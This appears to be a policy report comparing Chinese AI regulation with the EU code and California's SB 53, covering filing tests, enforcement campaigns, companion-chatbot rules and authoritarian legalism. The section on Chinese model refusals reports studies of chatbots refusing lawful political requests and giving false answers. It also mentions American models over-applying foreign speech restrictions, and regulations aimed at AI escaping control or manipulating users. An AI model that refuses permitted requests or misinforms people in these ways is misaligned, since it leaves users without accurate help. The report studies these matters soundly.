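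All 31 risks go into a single score, with no separate minimum for each. The bank might have only 20 privacy questions, so about 10 would appear in the sample. A chatbot that disclosed private information in response to all 10 would use 10 of its 100 permitted failures.

By the same arithmetic, the test is surprisingly lenient on politics. If the question bank has 50 questions on each of the three plainly political risks, about 75 of them would be in the sample, and a model that failed all 75 but no others would still pass with 92.5 percent. But it would fail the refusal test if it also answered all the political questions it should refuse. If the bank of 500 questions for that test has the minimum of 20 on each risk, about 36 of the 300 sampled would concern those three risks. Answering all 36 would lower the refusal rate to 88 percent, below the required 95.

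Political control is therefore strictest in the refusal test, which is equally strict on discrimination, terrorism and pornography. The test need not include any questions on privacy, defamation or bad medical advice. These figures describe the written standard, but officials may use other questions when they test a model for filing. Bit Wise found no official information on what those questions are.

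### Safety in the EU and California

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold covers the most advanced models and leaves out most chatbot companies.

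A developer that signs the chapter must write a safety framework and assess each model for four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. It must decide in advance how much risk it will accept and explain its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office in a report on each model. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators. It must protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, within two days if the model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

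California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

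When they release a new model, these developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

| | China: filing and the 2025 standard | EU: safety chapter of the code | California: SB 53 |
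|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Public services able to influence opinion | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Developers of the largest models |
| Main harms | 31 kinds of bad content | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation | Incidents with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Who sets the pass mark | The state | The developer, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny | The developer |
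| Government's role before release | Tests the model and can hold it back | Receives a report on the model | None required |
| Models used only inside the company | Exempt | Duties attach mainly to models meant for the market | Covered |

The tests barely overlap. A model that wrote the leaflet from Chengdu would not breach the EU code or SB 53. A model could also meet every numerical target in the Chinese standard while giving useful help to someone developing a pathogen, since none of the standard's 31 risks mentions weapons.

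The EU's category of harmful manipulation is the Western rule closest to China's concern with public opinion. It covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs through deception or personalised persuasion, and a government could in principle interpret this definition too broadly. But the developer does the assessment, and the EU has no official list of opinions that a model may not express.

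This comparison leaves out many protections for ordinary users in the West because they are in other laws. The EU has its data protection regulation and the AI Act's labelling rules. In California, a separate law, SB 243, sets duties for companion chatbots, including protecting minors and dealing with suicidal users. The Chinese standard puts such protections in the same document as the political tests, so comparing only "safety" documents makes Western governments look less interested in consumers than they are.

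### What Chinese models refuse

The best evidence of how these requirements affect users comes from studies that put political questions to Chinese models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton compared four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with five American ones (two versions of Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). They drew 145 questions about Chinese politics from Human Rights Watch reports, events censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They put each question to most of the models in 100 separate conversations.

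| Model, asked in Chinese | Share of answers that were refusals |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| The five American models | 0 to 2.8% |

Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range, at about 8 percent.

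Pan and Xu tested several explanations other than censorship. All the models refused less in English than in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, which suggests that Chinese-language training data is not the main cause. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions about China, where it should have persisted if Chinese developers were simply less skilled or more cautious.

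ChatGLM, the most open of the four Chinese models, was also the only one whose tested version predated the Interim Measures. That is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might also explain the difference. They do not claim to have shown that the rules caused the gap. Three of the four models date from 2023, and all four predate the 2025 standard.

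*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that is better designed to separate political control from general caution. It tested ten models, including recent ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, on 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China.

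The models also refused requests that involved mobilising other people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the proposed activity was peaceful and supported the government. This resembles the pattern in earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often left harsh criticism alone but removed posts that might bring people together. However, the models also refused some criticism that involved no organising.

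The simple comparison between countries gave a much weaker result. Liu and colleagues estimated that Chinese models refused political requests 18.4 percentage points more often than American ones, after subtracting the difference on other harmful requests. But a randomisation test gave a p-value of 0.243, so chance could easily explain the gap, and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Averages of this kind depend heavily on which models researchers pick, and Pan and Xu's probably do too. The comparison within each model is more reliable, although it cannot show whether regulation, training data or the developer's own caution produced the pattern.

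A refusal can also come from a separate filter outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics, found that DeepSeek's API sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. The paired test accounts in a Chinese filing let officials check both the model and the filter.

A Chinese model may seem quite ordinary outside politics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested several companies' models from July to September 2025 with prompts on a wide range of social issues. DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of the English prompts and 2.7 percent of the Chinese ones, and its refusals were strongly concentrated on topics that are sensitive in China.

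Some American models have a related problem. In 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from five American companies and DeepSeek. It gave them identical political prompts about countries with restrictive and permissive speech laws (Fortune, 2026). Some American models behaved as if the restrictions of authoritarian countries applied to users elsewhere. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that applications built on such models could inadvertently spread those restrictions. No law in the United States requires this behavior, so a political refusal is not always a sign of state control.

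### Which ends the Chinese tests serve

Much of the 2025 standard protects users. If a service is suitable for minors, guardians must be able to limit how long minors use it, and the provider may not sell minors paid services beyond their legal capacity to buy. If it is unsuitable, the provider must keep minors out. Users must be able to opt out of having their conversations used for training, for instance through an option within four clicks of the main screen. Providers must tell users about the service's limitations and the personal data it collects, and set time limits for handling complaints. They must also label generated images and video as national rules require.

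Any developer who trains on text from the open web would struggle to meet the standard's rules on personal data. A provider needs a person's consent, or another legal basis, before training on their information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. Assessors draw at least 4,000 items from the training data, and a single item of personal information without such a basis counts as a failure. The standard's American translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

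Fraud has no category of its own. A scam message would probably count as false and harmful information, or as content that other laws prohibit. Other Chinese regulations fill some of the gaps. Xie, Ren and Zhou's (2026) guide to Chinese AI rules for the law firm Han Kun lists a ban on unreasonable price discrimination by algorithm, and requirements to let users turn off personalised recommendations and to adapt services for elderly people. The government would not need any of these rules if its only aim were to silence critics.

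The same provision can be used both to protect the public and to monitor it. Providers must scan what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. This could stop a fraudster who wants fake bank messages, but also someone who keeps asking about Liu Xiaobo. Under TC260's technical document of February 2024, on which the drafters based the 2025 standard, providers were to act after three such entries in a row or five in a day. The standard lets providers set the number themselves but does not change what counts as unhealthy.

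The Chinese tests protect both consumers and the Party's hold on public opinion. For most questions, including those about receptionists and painkillers, these aims do not conflict. Where they do, the political aim takes priority. The standard makes no exception for accurate answers that harm the national image, and the officials who test models put content first. The tests therefore protect users, but not their access to information that the state wants to withhold.

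A foreign government can therefore learn very little from a completed filing about whether a model poses the dangers that concern EU or California regulators. The procedure behind the filing may be more useful. Chinese officials already get access to a model before the public does, with its filters on and off, and can send it back until they are satisfied. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires government testing before release. Bit Wise suggests that such a licensing system could become a powerful tool for governing the risks of the most advanced AI, if the Chinese government chose to test for them.

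## What is authoritarian legalism?

Authoritarian legalism is the use of law by a government that law does not effectively bind. It is one name for the arrangement in China, where officials can delay a chatbot's release until it satisfies them. Whether they might one day use that power against a model that helps people build weapons depends partly on what constrains the officials. Most of the theory of authoritarian legalism predates AI.

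The phrase "rule of law" appears in the OECD's second principle, in the G20 text that China supported, and among China's twelve core socialist values. Lawyers in democracies normally use it to mean that the law binds rulers too, and that courts the rulers do not control can enforce it against them. Under rule by law, leaders govern through statutes and courts, often in an orderly way, but are not bound by them.

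The Party's own slogan is *yifa zhiguo* (依法治国). Susan Trevaskes, who studies Chinese law, translates it in *Interpreting the Rule of Law in China* (Made in China Journal) as governing the country "in accordance with the law". The slogan began in the 1990s as a call for officials to rely more on laws and regulations. Trevaskes stresses that it does not mean separating the Party from the state.

### The dual state

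The best-known model of such a system comes from *The Dual State* (1941), a study of Nazi Germany by Ernst Fraenkel, a Jewish lawyer who had left the country. *The dual state (1938)* (2025), an essay on the book, describes a "normative state" of fairly traditional law that governed business, contracts and property, alongside a "prerogative state" of edicts and orders from the regime.

*Legal Theory and the Politics of Legal Space* (Dyzenhaus, 2021) describes how ordinary law governed only as long as officials of the prerogative state did not find it inconvenient. Two shopkeepers with a contract dispute could expect a normal judgment, but the regime could intervene at any time if it took an interest in one of them.

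Several scholars apply the idea to China without claiming that China resembles Nazi Germany in other ways. Pils (2023) argues in *China's Dual State Revival Under Xi Jinping* that a dual state has returned under Xi. Li's *"Rule of Law" in a Party-State* describes two sets of norms, the Party's and the state's, that operate side by side. Chinese lawyers have a saying that law decides small cases and politics decides big ones.

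*High Theory in Chinese Law*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, criticises attempts to explain a whole legal system with one construct such as "rule by law". Two categories are better than one, but AI doesn't fit neatly into two. A chatbot is both a commercial product and a channel for political speech, so a company can deal with both kinds of state in a single filing.

### Why autocrats want courts

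A ruler above the law might seem to have little use for judges. Tom Ginsburg and Tamir Moustafa, in their introduction to the book *Rule by Law* (2008), list five uses that authoritarian governments have for courts:

- controlling society and sidelining opponents
- making the regime look legitimate
- keeping lower officials in line and settling disputes between factions
- reassuring traders and investors
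- letting judges take the blame for unpopular decisions

Most of these uses fail if the courts are a sham. A judge who always sides with the mayor is no use to an investor, or to a leader who wants to hear about corrupt mayors. So an autocrat has selfish reasons to give courts some real independence from everyone else.

*China's Turn Toward Law* (2019), by Taisu Zhang and Ginsburg, argues that China has turned toward law, in response to the legal scholar Carl Minzner, who had warned in 2011 of a Chinese "turn against law". In their account, Xi's government moved control of local courts' budgets from cities and counties to the provinces, cut the number of judges who could decide cases by more than a third, and paid the rest better. A 2015 regulation required courts to record any attempt by officials to interfere in a case, with penalties up to criminal prosecution, and by 2016 the authorities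 had publicly shamed a number of offenders.

Part of their explanation is that Beijing cannot directly watch all of China's more than 2,000 county-level governments, and courts help it discipline them. They also think the Chinese public has come to expect officials to follow the law, so a leader can win support by enforcing it against corrupt officials.

Zhang and Ginsburg call it implausible that law constrains Xi or the Party leadership in any real sense, and they think China's legal reforms probably strengthen both. The government that made these reforms also arrested lawyers who used the courts to defend people's rights. Zhang and Ginsburg accept the label "rule by law" and do not claim that China is moving towards the rule of law, but they add that public expectations would now make it very damaging for the Party to abandon legality. This is a forecast, and the reforms they describe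 cannot prove it, because those reforms mostly show what the leadership chose to do.

### When elected leaders do it

A related term, autocratic legalism, applies to democracies. The legal scholar Fabio de Sa e Silva credits Corrales with coining it and Kim Lane Scheppele with spreading it among legal scholars. In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), Scheppele uses it to describe elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power by constitutional and legal means.

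Her main example is Hungary under Viktor Orbán. In 2010 his government won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in parliament, more than the two-thirds needed to change the constitution. It lowered the retirement age for judges, which opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies to new appointments. It also added judges to the constitutional court while letting individuals bring complaints there, so critics could not easily tell whether it was packing the court or helping it handle more cases.

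Every step was lawful. Poland's government, which followed a similar path, claimed it had borrowed its judicial reforms from another EU country. Comparing such laws clause by clause with those of healthier democracies might have revealed little to object to. Scheppele also thought Poland had the better chance of recovery, and its opposition did win the 2023 election.

China is not a case of autocratic legalism in this sense, because no elected leader there had a liberal constitution to dismantle. But the idea matters for the AI principles because Hungary was among the OECD members that adopted them in 2019, including the passage on the rule of law, nine years after Orbán's government began to take over the courts.

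### The mechanism in four steps

Authoritarian legalism usually works like this:

1. A law uses terms broad enough to cover many kinds of conduct.
2. Officials decide what the terms mean in each case, and they answer to their superiors.
3. No court outside the leadership's control can overrule them.
4. The law binds the state itself loosely or not at all.

Democracies have vague statutes, powerful officials and exemptions for their police and armies, but they are much less likely to have all of these without independent review.

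The Interim Measures fit the pattern fairly well. They ban content that harms the national image, and they forbid infringing intellectual property without specifying whether training a model on copyrighted text counts. The CAC decides which services could influence public opinion and when a model is ready. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction or, if the circumstances are "serious", suspend the service. The pass marks in the 2025 standard have made part of this more predictable, but they have not clarified what counts as harm to the national image.

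Chinese companies can sue government agencies, and the courts have gained power over such cases under Xi. But the courts cannot strike down ministry-level rules such as the Interim Measures. Unlike an ordinary agency, the CAC is a Party organ as well as a state one, and it draws its authority from a commission that Xi chairs. Developers do not appear to have sued it over a filing. The Measures also do not cover the state's in-house models.

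### Personal data in the hands of the state

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is a more interesting test because it expressly covers state bodies. "Exemption" is therefore slightly too strong a word. The law does treat them more gently than companies:

| | Company | State body |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for collecting data | Usually consent, with separate consent for sensitive data such as faces | Needs no consent if the data are necessary for its legal duties |
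| Telling people | Required, unless the law demands secrecy | Not required if it would impede those duties |
| Sanction | Fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover | Order to correct; discipline for the staff responsible |

All four steps appear here. "Legal duties" is a broad term, especially for the police, whose duties include keeping public order. The body that wants the data decides whether telling people would interfere with its duties. If it misuses the data, its superiors or another regulator correct it, and the public may never learn of it.

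In 2019, before the law existed, a law professor named Guo Bing sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over its face recognition cameras. The courts ordered the park to delete his facial data and pay him 1,038 yuan. If the police had scanned his face on the street, the law would now require their cameras to serve public security and have a visible sign. It would not require his consent, so he would have much less chance of winning.

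Democracies also favour their own police and armies. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU's data protection regulation lets each member state decide whether to fine public bodies. But independent courts can intervene. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled that the police in South Wales had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The ruling forced the police to write down limits on how they used the technology, and they later resumed using it under a revised policy.

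### Law as a signal to industry

Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Interim Measures offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal to companies, investors and officials that Beijing supports the industry. Much commentary instead treats the Measures as a burden on Chinese AI companies.

She builds on the American legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argues that a law can change behaviour without any threat of punishment. People learn from it what others want, and they can use it to coordinate. Most drivers keep to the correct side of the road because they expect others to, and the threat of a fine has little effect.

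Angela Huyue Zhang thinks this effect is especially strong in China, where policy often outranks law and people therefore read laws for hints about policy. For two decades, Chinese technology companies raised money abroad through a corporate structure that got around the limits on foreign ownership. A 2015 draft law would have imposed stricter controls on that structure. The final version, in 2019, did not mention it, and many investors took this as permission.

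She reads the Interim Measures the same way. The changes between the April draft and the July text signaled to the industry that officials who supported AI development had prevailed over those who wanted strict controls. Seven bodies signed the final version, which made this signal more credible than a speech by one minister would have been. On 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Measures took effect, the CAC approved the first 11 companies. She points out that the government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to treat them harshly. She describes the result as strict control of information combined with friendly treatment of the industry on almost everything else.

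The argument explains the softening of the draft well, but she infers the signal from the wording and timing of the rules and does not show that investment rose in response. She concedes that an "interim" rule is a weak commitment. Her claim that the approval process had become looser is based on interviews from December 2023 and fits poorly with later interviews in ChinaTalk. Her article also predates the 2025 standard and its protections for users, so "little protective value" was a fairer description in early 2024 than it is now.

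### Companies in court

A Chinese court had just used these rules to hold an AI company accountable for an infringement when Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that nobody had yet done so. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled that a company had infringed copyright because its website generated pictures that closely resembled Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Citing the Interim Measures, the court also found that the company had failed in its duty of care, because it had no complaints channel, did not warn users about infringement and did not label the pictures as AI-generated. The clauses requiring these measures are among those that look most like the OECD Principles.

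Two months later the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor. A media company had passed recordings of her voice to a software company, which used them to build a text-to-speech product. The court held that her rights in her voice extended to an AI imitation that people could recognise, and it awarded her 250,000 yuan.

A third case is more ambiguous. In November 2023 the same Beijing court held in *Li v. Liu* that copyright could protect an image made with Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator. Li had made the image by choosing the prompts and settings, and the judges treated the software as a tool, much like a camera. Angela Huyue Zhang thinks the court was following Beijing's pro-growth line, and the presiding judge did say that copyright would encourage people to use AI creatively. But this was an ordinary dispute between two private people, and the court gave reasons that a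 judge in another country could accept or reject on their merits. American authorities have generally refused copyright for such images.

These rulings, together with the penalties for local officials who interfere in trials, show that Chinese law binds more than the powerless, but not that it binds the state when the leadership's interests are at stake. No government body was a defendant in any of the three cases, and political speech was not the deciding issue in any of them. The Guangzhou court awarded only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), which is consistent with the view that China treats its AI industry leniently. Courts in Fraenkel's normative state would have reached similar judgments.

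Chen and Xu, in *State, society, and market* (2025), object to a habit in Western writing on China of tracing every policy back to the survival of the regime. Rules that help the economy are attributed to the Party's need for growth, and rules that help ordinary people to its need for stability. Chen and Xu argue that social values and commercial interests shaped important parts of the rules they studied on protecting minors and on online content. Their objection is fair, because a theory that can explain every possible rule this way does little to explain why a particular rule was adopted.

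### What the theory predicts

The theory is more about how rules are enforced than what they contain. It predicts that officials will apply a rule when that serves the leadership and let it lapse when it doesn't. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could shut down would threaten the Party as much as anyone else. The Party could therefore enforce a ban on AI systems that pose these risks very strictly, without the lawsuits that would slow an American regulator.

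Angela Huyue Zhang expects Beijing to act decisively once a danger becomes obvious, because failure would damage its legitimacy. But she worries that while a risk is still uncertain, regulators who take their cues from above may wait for a signal. She cites China's handling of Covid-19 as a case where a delayed response made a crisis harder to reverse.

Courts, voters, journalists and injured people who can sue press a democratic regulator to enforce its rules, and some of that pressure continues when the government loses interest in a rule. In China most of the pressure comes from the leadership, so strict enforcement could end without any change to the text. A foreign government that relied on a Chinese safety rule would have to ask whether the leadership still wanted it, and whether the rule covered military and police systems, which even a well-enforced rule for companies might leave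 out.

If the theory is right, enforcement should tighten and loosen with the leadership's priorities while the wording of the rules stays the same, and regulators should act against companies far more often than against state bodies. If Chinese regulators instead punished similar violations in similar ways year after year, whoever committed them, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

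## How selectively are AI rules enforced?

No regulator has the staff to pursue every offence, so all of them choose their cases. Enforcement counts as selective here when officials apply a general rule to some offenders or at some times and not others, for reasons the rule does not state. Researchers can detect it by comparing who was penalised for similar offences, when, and what else was happening at the time. China's enforcement record is long enough for this comparison, although its largest penalties fell on internet companies before chatbots had a mass market.

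### Alibaba and Didi

From 2015 Alibaba, then China's largest online retailer, pressed merchants not to sell on rival platforms. The Anti-Monopoly Law had been in force since 2008, but for about five years officials did little to stop this. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later the authorities stopped the stock listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. In December the market regulator opened an antitrust case against Alibaba, and in April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China.

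The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC announced a cybersecurity review, and two days after that it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In July 2022 it fined the company 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for breaking three data laws. It found that Didi's violations had gone on for seven years and included unlawfully collecting 107 million records of passengers' faces. The CAC also said that Didi had endangered national security, but it gave no details.

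Both companies probably did break the law. In October 2021 the market regulator also fined Meituan, a food delivery company, 3.4 billion yuan for much the same practice as Alibaba's, so the antitrust cases were about more than Jack Ma's speech. The timing is harder to explain from the statutes. Alibaba's conduct was as unlawful in 2017 as in 2020, and Didi's passengers needed protection long before it listed in New York.

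Angela Huyue Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) explains such cases as parts of a cycle. At first the leadership wants growth, so regulators hold back and problems pile up. When the leadership signals displeasure, agencies that had done little compete to look tough and go too far. Investors become alarmed, the economy suffers, and the leadership signals that it wants restraint. The 2020–2022 crackdown unnerved investors and deterred new consumer technology businesses, which Zhang thinks helps explain why Beijing later handled AI so gently.

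The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* reports how she applies this to AI. She saw AI regulation as being in a lenient phase. She said every successful Chinese AI company has a local government protecting it, and officials who wanted stronger technology were prevailing over the internet regulators. She thought a large-scale abuse of AI that threatened social stability could suddenly end this phase.

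Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a similar pattern but give a different cause. They divide Chinese AI policy into a permissive era from 2017, a crackdown from early 2020, a "catch-up" era after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and a "crossroads" that began with the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. In their view, the leadership tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. The economy matters too. Growth was 8.4 percent in 2021, the year of Alibaba's fine, and 3.1 percent in 2022. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, a month before the CAC published the softened Interim Measures.

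Both theories rest on a single crackdown, which many theories could explain, but they differ about what comes next. Angela Huyue Zhang's model predicts a sudden tightening after a scandal. Singer and Sheehan think the two forces they identify have pulled in opposite directions since DeepSeek's success, because confidence is high but the economy is weak. They therefore expect Beijing's next moves to be unusually hard to predict. The enforcement figures since DeepSeek's success are the closest thing to a test of the two theories.

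### Filings and clean-up campaigns

Judging by the industry's output, the filing system has not held it back much. The table combines figures from the annual report of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), as given in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and from the CAC's latest notice.

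| Date | Services filed so far | Average per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 50 |

The pace of model filings has risen every year. Registrations by companies that build on someone else's filed model are growing even faster, with 224 in September and October 2026 alone. An app on the market must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, so an unfiled service is fairly easy to spot.

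The CAC pursues unfiled services mostly through campaigns, a routine tool of Chinese government. Officials name a problem, concentrate on it for a few months, publish totals and move on. The CAC calls its internet campaigns *Qinglang* ("clear and bright") and has run one on AI in each of the past two years. The National Law Review lists targets of the 2025 campaign, including models whose providers had skipped the filing, "one-click undressing" tools and the cloning of faces and voices. The four-month 2026 campaign added some cultural offences. *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, lists among them the distortion of classic literature and "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with muddled logic and harmful values.

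| | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products, sites and apps dealt with | 3,500 | 14,000 | 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | 960,000 | 6 million | 5.6 million |
| Accounts penalised | 3,700 | 26,000 | 49,000 |

The 2025 totals come from Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The 2026 totals come from CAC statements in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), published in July, and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), published in September.

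Officials acted against four times as many AI products in the first phase of the 2026 campaign as in the first phase of the earlier one, although the Interim Measures had not changed. This fits a theory of selective enforcement, in which officials apply the same text more strictly when their priorities shift. The figures support some tightening, but they cannot show how much, partly because the market also grew. There were about two and a half times as many filed services at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, and nobody knows how many unfiled ones there were. The 2026 phase also seems to have lasted somewhat longer, each campaign has its own list of targets, and a product counted as "dealt with" may have received anything from a warning to a shutdown.

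Small operators lost their apps, while large platforms received praise and advice. The July statement names five large technology companies, all for good conduct. Huawei's app store had started to check filings and labels, Alibaba had improved its filters, and DeepSeek had built checks for malicious samples into its data collection. Zhipu had built a model to review content, and MiniMax was blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software. Provincial offices also advised the big platforms. Zhejiang's office, for example, offered important local platforms individual compliance consultations.

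This need not be favouritism. Large companies have compliance departments and have completed their filings, while a two-person company selling face-swapping software often has no compliance staff and hasn't filed. But the September statement masks the names of the accounts and apps it lists as offenders, so outsiders can't check whether a large company did the same thing and was only warned privately.

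The September statement describes seven types of case:

- rewriting classics such as *Journey to the West* for clicks
- faking disaster scenes and other false news, including AI "people" who sell goods to the elderly
- impersonating public figures
- mass-producing violent or vulgar videos
- harming minors, for instance with violent cartoons aimed at children
- running bot accounts that post and comment as if they were people
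- offering chatbot characters with pornographic content

Most democratic governments would want to act on at least four of these. None of them concerns criticism of the Party. This may be because the campaign is mostly about fraud, pornography and spam, or because censors deal with political material continuously and don't publish totals. The *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the New York-based advocacy group Human Rights in China, gives an example of the second. After a light aircraft hit Beijing's tallest skyscraper, all mention of the crash disappeared from popular Chinese social media apps. A rule against fake disaster footage protects the public, but the same platforms had also removed genuine footage of a disaster.

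### The companion chatbot rules of 2026

Companion chatbots play a lasting character, such as a friend, a lover or a dead relative. The Chinese market for them was worth an estimated 50 billion yuan in 2025. On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for services that imitate a human personality and offer "sustained emotional interaction". The rules took effect on 15 July and do not cover customer service bots, tutors or office assistants.

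Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes China's rules for AI companions. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service. Providers must give users a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user talks of suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers may not flatter users to the point of dependence, or manipulate their feelings to push them into unreasonable decisions. A provider must send the provincial CAC office a safety assessment before launch, and again on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The rules also repeat the usual ban on subversive content and add "historical nihilism", the Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its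 past.

Between the December 2025 draft and the final text, the CAC gave way to industry on some points but not on others. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, compares the two versions. The draft would have required a human to take over a conversation in an emergency such as a threat of suicide, while the final text requires only "necessary intervention measures". The final text also has a narrower scope and adds childcare to the list of encouraged uses. But its protections for children are stricter, and its complete ban on virtual partners for minors is new.

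The largest platforms then went further than the rules required. The three big general-purpose chatbots all closed their companion features, for adults as well as children, as Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, describes:

| Chatbot | Owner | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Tencent | Closed its companion service on 30 June |
| Qianwen (Qwen) | Alibaba | Closed its companion service on 15 July, with immediate effect |
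| Doubao | ByteDance | Closed the feature on 15 July; users had until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, a separate ByteDance app |

Doubao had about 345 million monthly users, so moving its characters into a separate app affected far more people than any AI fine has. The possible fines are too small to explain the move. For violations that no other law punishes, regulators may fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct them or the case is serious, and 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (at most roughly $30,000) if it endangers life or health and harm results. Alibaba's antitrust fine was 91,000 times that maximum. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a much greater threat to a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. The move probably also spared ByteDance from applying the companion rules to everything Doubao does.

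Enforcement looks much weaker when examined in detail. Roeingh found that Maoxiang's privacy policy still said the app "may" check a user's age, and that a user could enter the mode for minors just by declaring an age. China's national identity system could in theory make age checks easy, but children borrow adults' numbers. The phrase "sustained emotional interaction" remains vague, so companies decide for themselves whether a product is an assistant or a companion.

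Officials gave understandable reasons for the rules. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20 percent "only wanted to chat with AI". The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) that many Chinese people suspected the government also wanted young women to have real boyfriends and then babies. Nobody has produced an official document to support this, and a government worried only about births would probably not have allowed adult companions to continue in other apps.

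Italy had dealt with a similar problem by penalising one company. In April 2025 its data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million for an inadequate privacy notice and for letting minors sign up without effective age checks. That is nearly 200 times the maximum under the Chinese companion rules. The fine was for stated breaches and Luka could contest it in court, but it changed much less in the wider market. Roeingh concludes that Europe protected companion users less well than China on several points, and that the European Commission's September 2026 proposal for a law on children's online safety would narrow the gap.

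### Whose interests get quick enforcement?

Sorted by the interest they mainly serve, the Chinese cases fall into a fairly clear order.

| Interest | Examples | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Political control | Tests of chatbots before launch; removal of posts on the Beijing crash | Quick and continuous |
| Protection of minors | Companion rules; action against pornographic chatbot characters | Quick at the largest platforms, weak on age checks |
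| Consumer and personal rights | Alibaba's merchants; Didi's passengers; labels on synthetic media | Slow, then sudden |
| Industrial growth | Faster filings; advice for large platforms | Light, and often in the form of help |
| Citizens' protection against the state's own AI | None in the campaign reports | Absent |

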